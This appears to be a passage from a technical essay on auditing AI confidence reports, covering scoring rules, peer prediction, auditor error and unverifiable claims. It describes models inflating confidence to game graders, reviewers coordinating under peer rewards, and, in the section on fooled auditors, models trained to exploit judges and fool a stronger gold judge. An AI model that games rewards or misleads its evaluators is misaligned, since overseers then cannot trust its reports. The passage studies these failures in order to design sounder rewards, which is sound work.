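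Auditing a random sample can be enough when the reward is for accuracy, but not when it is for confidence. In the example with one perfect check in ten, a model that believed an answer had a 0.5 chance of being correct still did best by reporting 0.95. If the developer instead uses those checks to correct the grader's rewards and gives each correction ten times the weight, the model's best report is 0.5 again.

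### Audits when the report affects the outcome

The audited score also removes the advantage a model could gain by influencing the judge. If the judge accepts claims more readily when the stated confidence is high, the correction subtracts the score based on the label the judge actually gave, so the influence cancels out on average. The auditor must not see the stated confidence, or the trusted labels would have the same problem.

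A harder problem arises when the report changes the truth itself, as a prediction of inflation might. Chan models a forecaster whose report q moves the event's probability from p to αq + (1 - α)p. An audit may expose a report that differs from p, with a probability that grows with the difference, and the forecaster then pays a penalty. If the expected penalty is (C/2)(q - p)², the best report under the Brier score is

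p + α(2p - 1) / (C + 2 - 4α)

or the nearest end of the scale, provided the denominator is positive. With p = 0.7 and α = 0.3, the forecaster does best by reporting 0.85 without audits, 0.74 with C = 2 and 0.71 with C = 10. Chan proves that no finite penalty makes honesty optimal under a strictly proper rule, except when p is 0, 0.5 or 1.

The solution is to pay a fixed amount for every report and let only the audit penalty depend on q. The forecaster then has nothing to gain from changing the event's probability, and minimises the penalty by reporting p. But the audit has to detect how far the report is from p, and nobody observes p. Chan acknowledges this and adds that it is unclear how to penalise an algorithm.

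For a biography, both difficulties largely disappear. Whenever an audit reveals the truth, the developer can subtract (q - y)²/r from the model's reward. The average penalty is (q - p)² + p(1 - p), which is smallest at q = p, and the developer doesn't need to know p to apply it. This calculation assumes that the report doesn't affect the truth, which holds for a question such as where a nineteenth-century botanist studied. The assumption can fail for an inflation forecast, because the forecaster could also reduce p(1 - p) by making inflation more predictable.

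### Spot checks and peer scores

In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) argue against using peer prediction to supplement a limited supply of trusted labels. Their main example is a course in which students grade one another and teaching assistants can regrade a few assignments. The assistants are unbiased but not perfectly accurate.

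Suppose a teaching assistant checks some of the assignments that students grade. In a simple scheme, a student's reward depends on agreement with the assistant if the assignment is checked, and is a fixed amount otherwise. This scheme gives stronger guarantees of honesty and needs fewer checks than a large set of peer-prediction methods that also use such checks.

This can happen with the reviewers who say "false" only about claims that contain an exact date. Under the Dasgupta-Ghosh reward, each of them earns 0.32 per claim. If one reviewer switches to honest answers while the others keep to the rule, that reviewer's peer reward falls to zero, so audits would have to add more than 0.32 per claim to make the switch worthwhile. With a fixed payment for unaudited claims, audits only have to outweigh the effort of honest work.

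Dasgupta and Ghosh show that even a small chance of review by a trusted reviewer is enough, in theory, to elicit honest reports. But a small chance also creates only a small incentive to be honest, which favours the simpler scheme in practice.

It is better to use peer reports without rewarding agreement. The developer can do this by putting another model's answer in place of z in the audited score. On average, the correction cancels that answer's contribution to the reward, so the models gain nothing by coordinating. The answer can still reduce noise if it is usually right. A fixed reward, by contrast, gives a learner no information about unaudited claims.

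### When the auditor can be fooled

If auditors make mistakes, the audited score elicits the probability that an auditor will accept the claim. Auditing still cancels the checker's errors, but not the auditors' own. Suppose auditors accept 2% of false claims and reject 5% of true ones, at the same rates for every claim. A model that believes a claim with probability p then does best by reporting 0.02 + 0.93p, which is about 0.86 when p is 0.9. If the error rates are known, the usual correction works, but not when the errors depend on the claim. For example, if the auditors consult the misprinted encyclopedia, auditing more often will only make the score reward "born in 1812" more reliably.

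A model may also learn to mislead the auditor. Gupta and Joshi's survey describes a study that trained models against model judges and evaluated them with a stronger "gold" judge. Models trained against judges that did not reason step by step produced answers that exploited those judges, while those trained against reasoning judges produced answers that also fooled the gold judge, which preferred them in 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing test. The survey lists protection against this as an open problem.

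An auditor can also answer the wrong question accurately. In another study in the survey, a strong judge correctly applied a list of grading criteria, but judges that did not use the list preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. In the botanist example, an auditor who asks only whether a source supports the claim will approve the misprint. Asking whether the claim is true may lead the auditor to look for a birth record.

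Developers can also check the audit's own labels. A model with search tools might check 5% of claims, and a panel of experts might recheck a tenth of those. Each level corrects the one below it, and the average reward again equals S(q, y) if the experts are right. However, the experts see only one claim in 200, so their corrections are multiplied by 200. At a report of 0.9, an error that only the experts catch brings a correction of -160. The experts may also need several rounds of challenges to get the labels right, as the specialists in the DeepFact study did.

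Some claims cannot be given a trusted label, for example because the only enrolment register was destroyed in a fire. Their audit probability is zero, so the proof by Moya and colleagues applies, and checker labels alone cannot guarantee a correct verdict. The developer can leave confidence on such claims out of the reward, so that training does not push it directly towards the checker's labels. Honesty learned on auditable claims may carry over to these claims, but nobody can measure whether it does without trusted labels. The developer also has to set the reward for these claims carefully. If each one receives a fixed reward above p², the expected RLCR reward for honest confidence on a checkable claim, the model can increase its reward by making claims that nobody can check.
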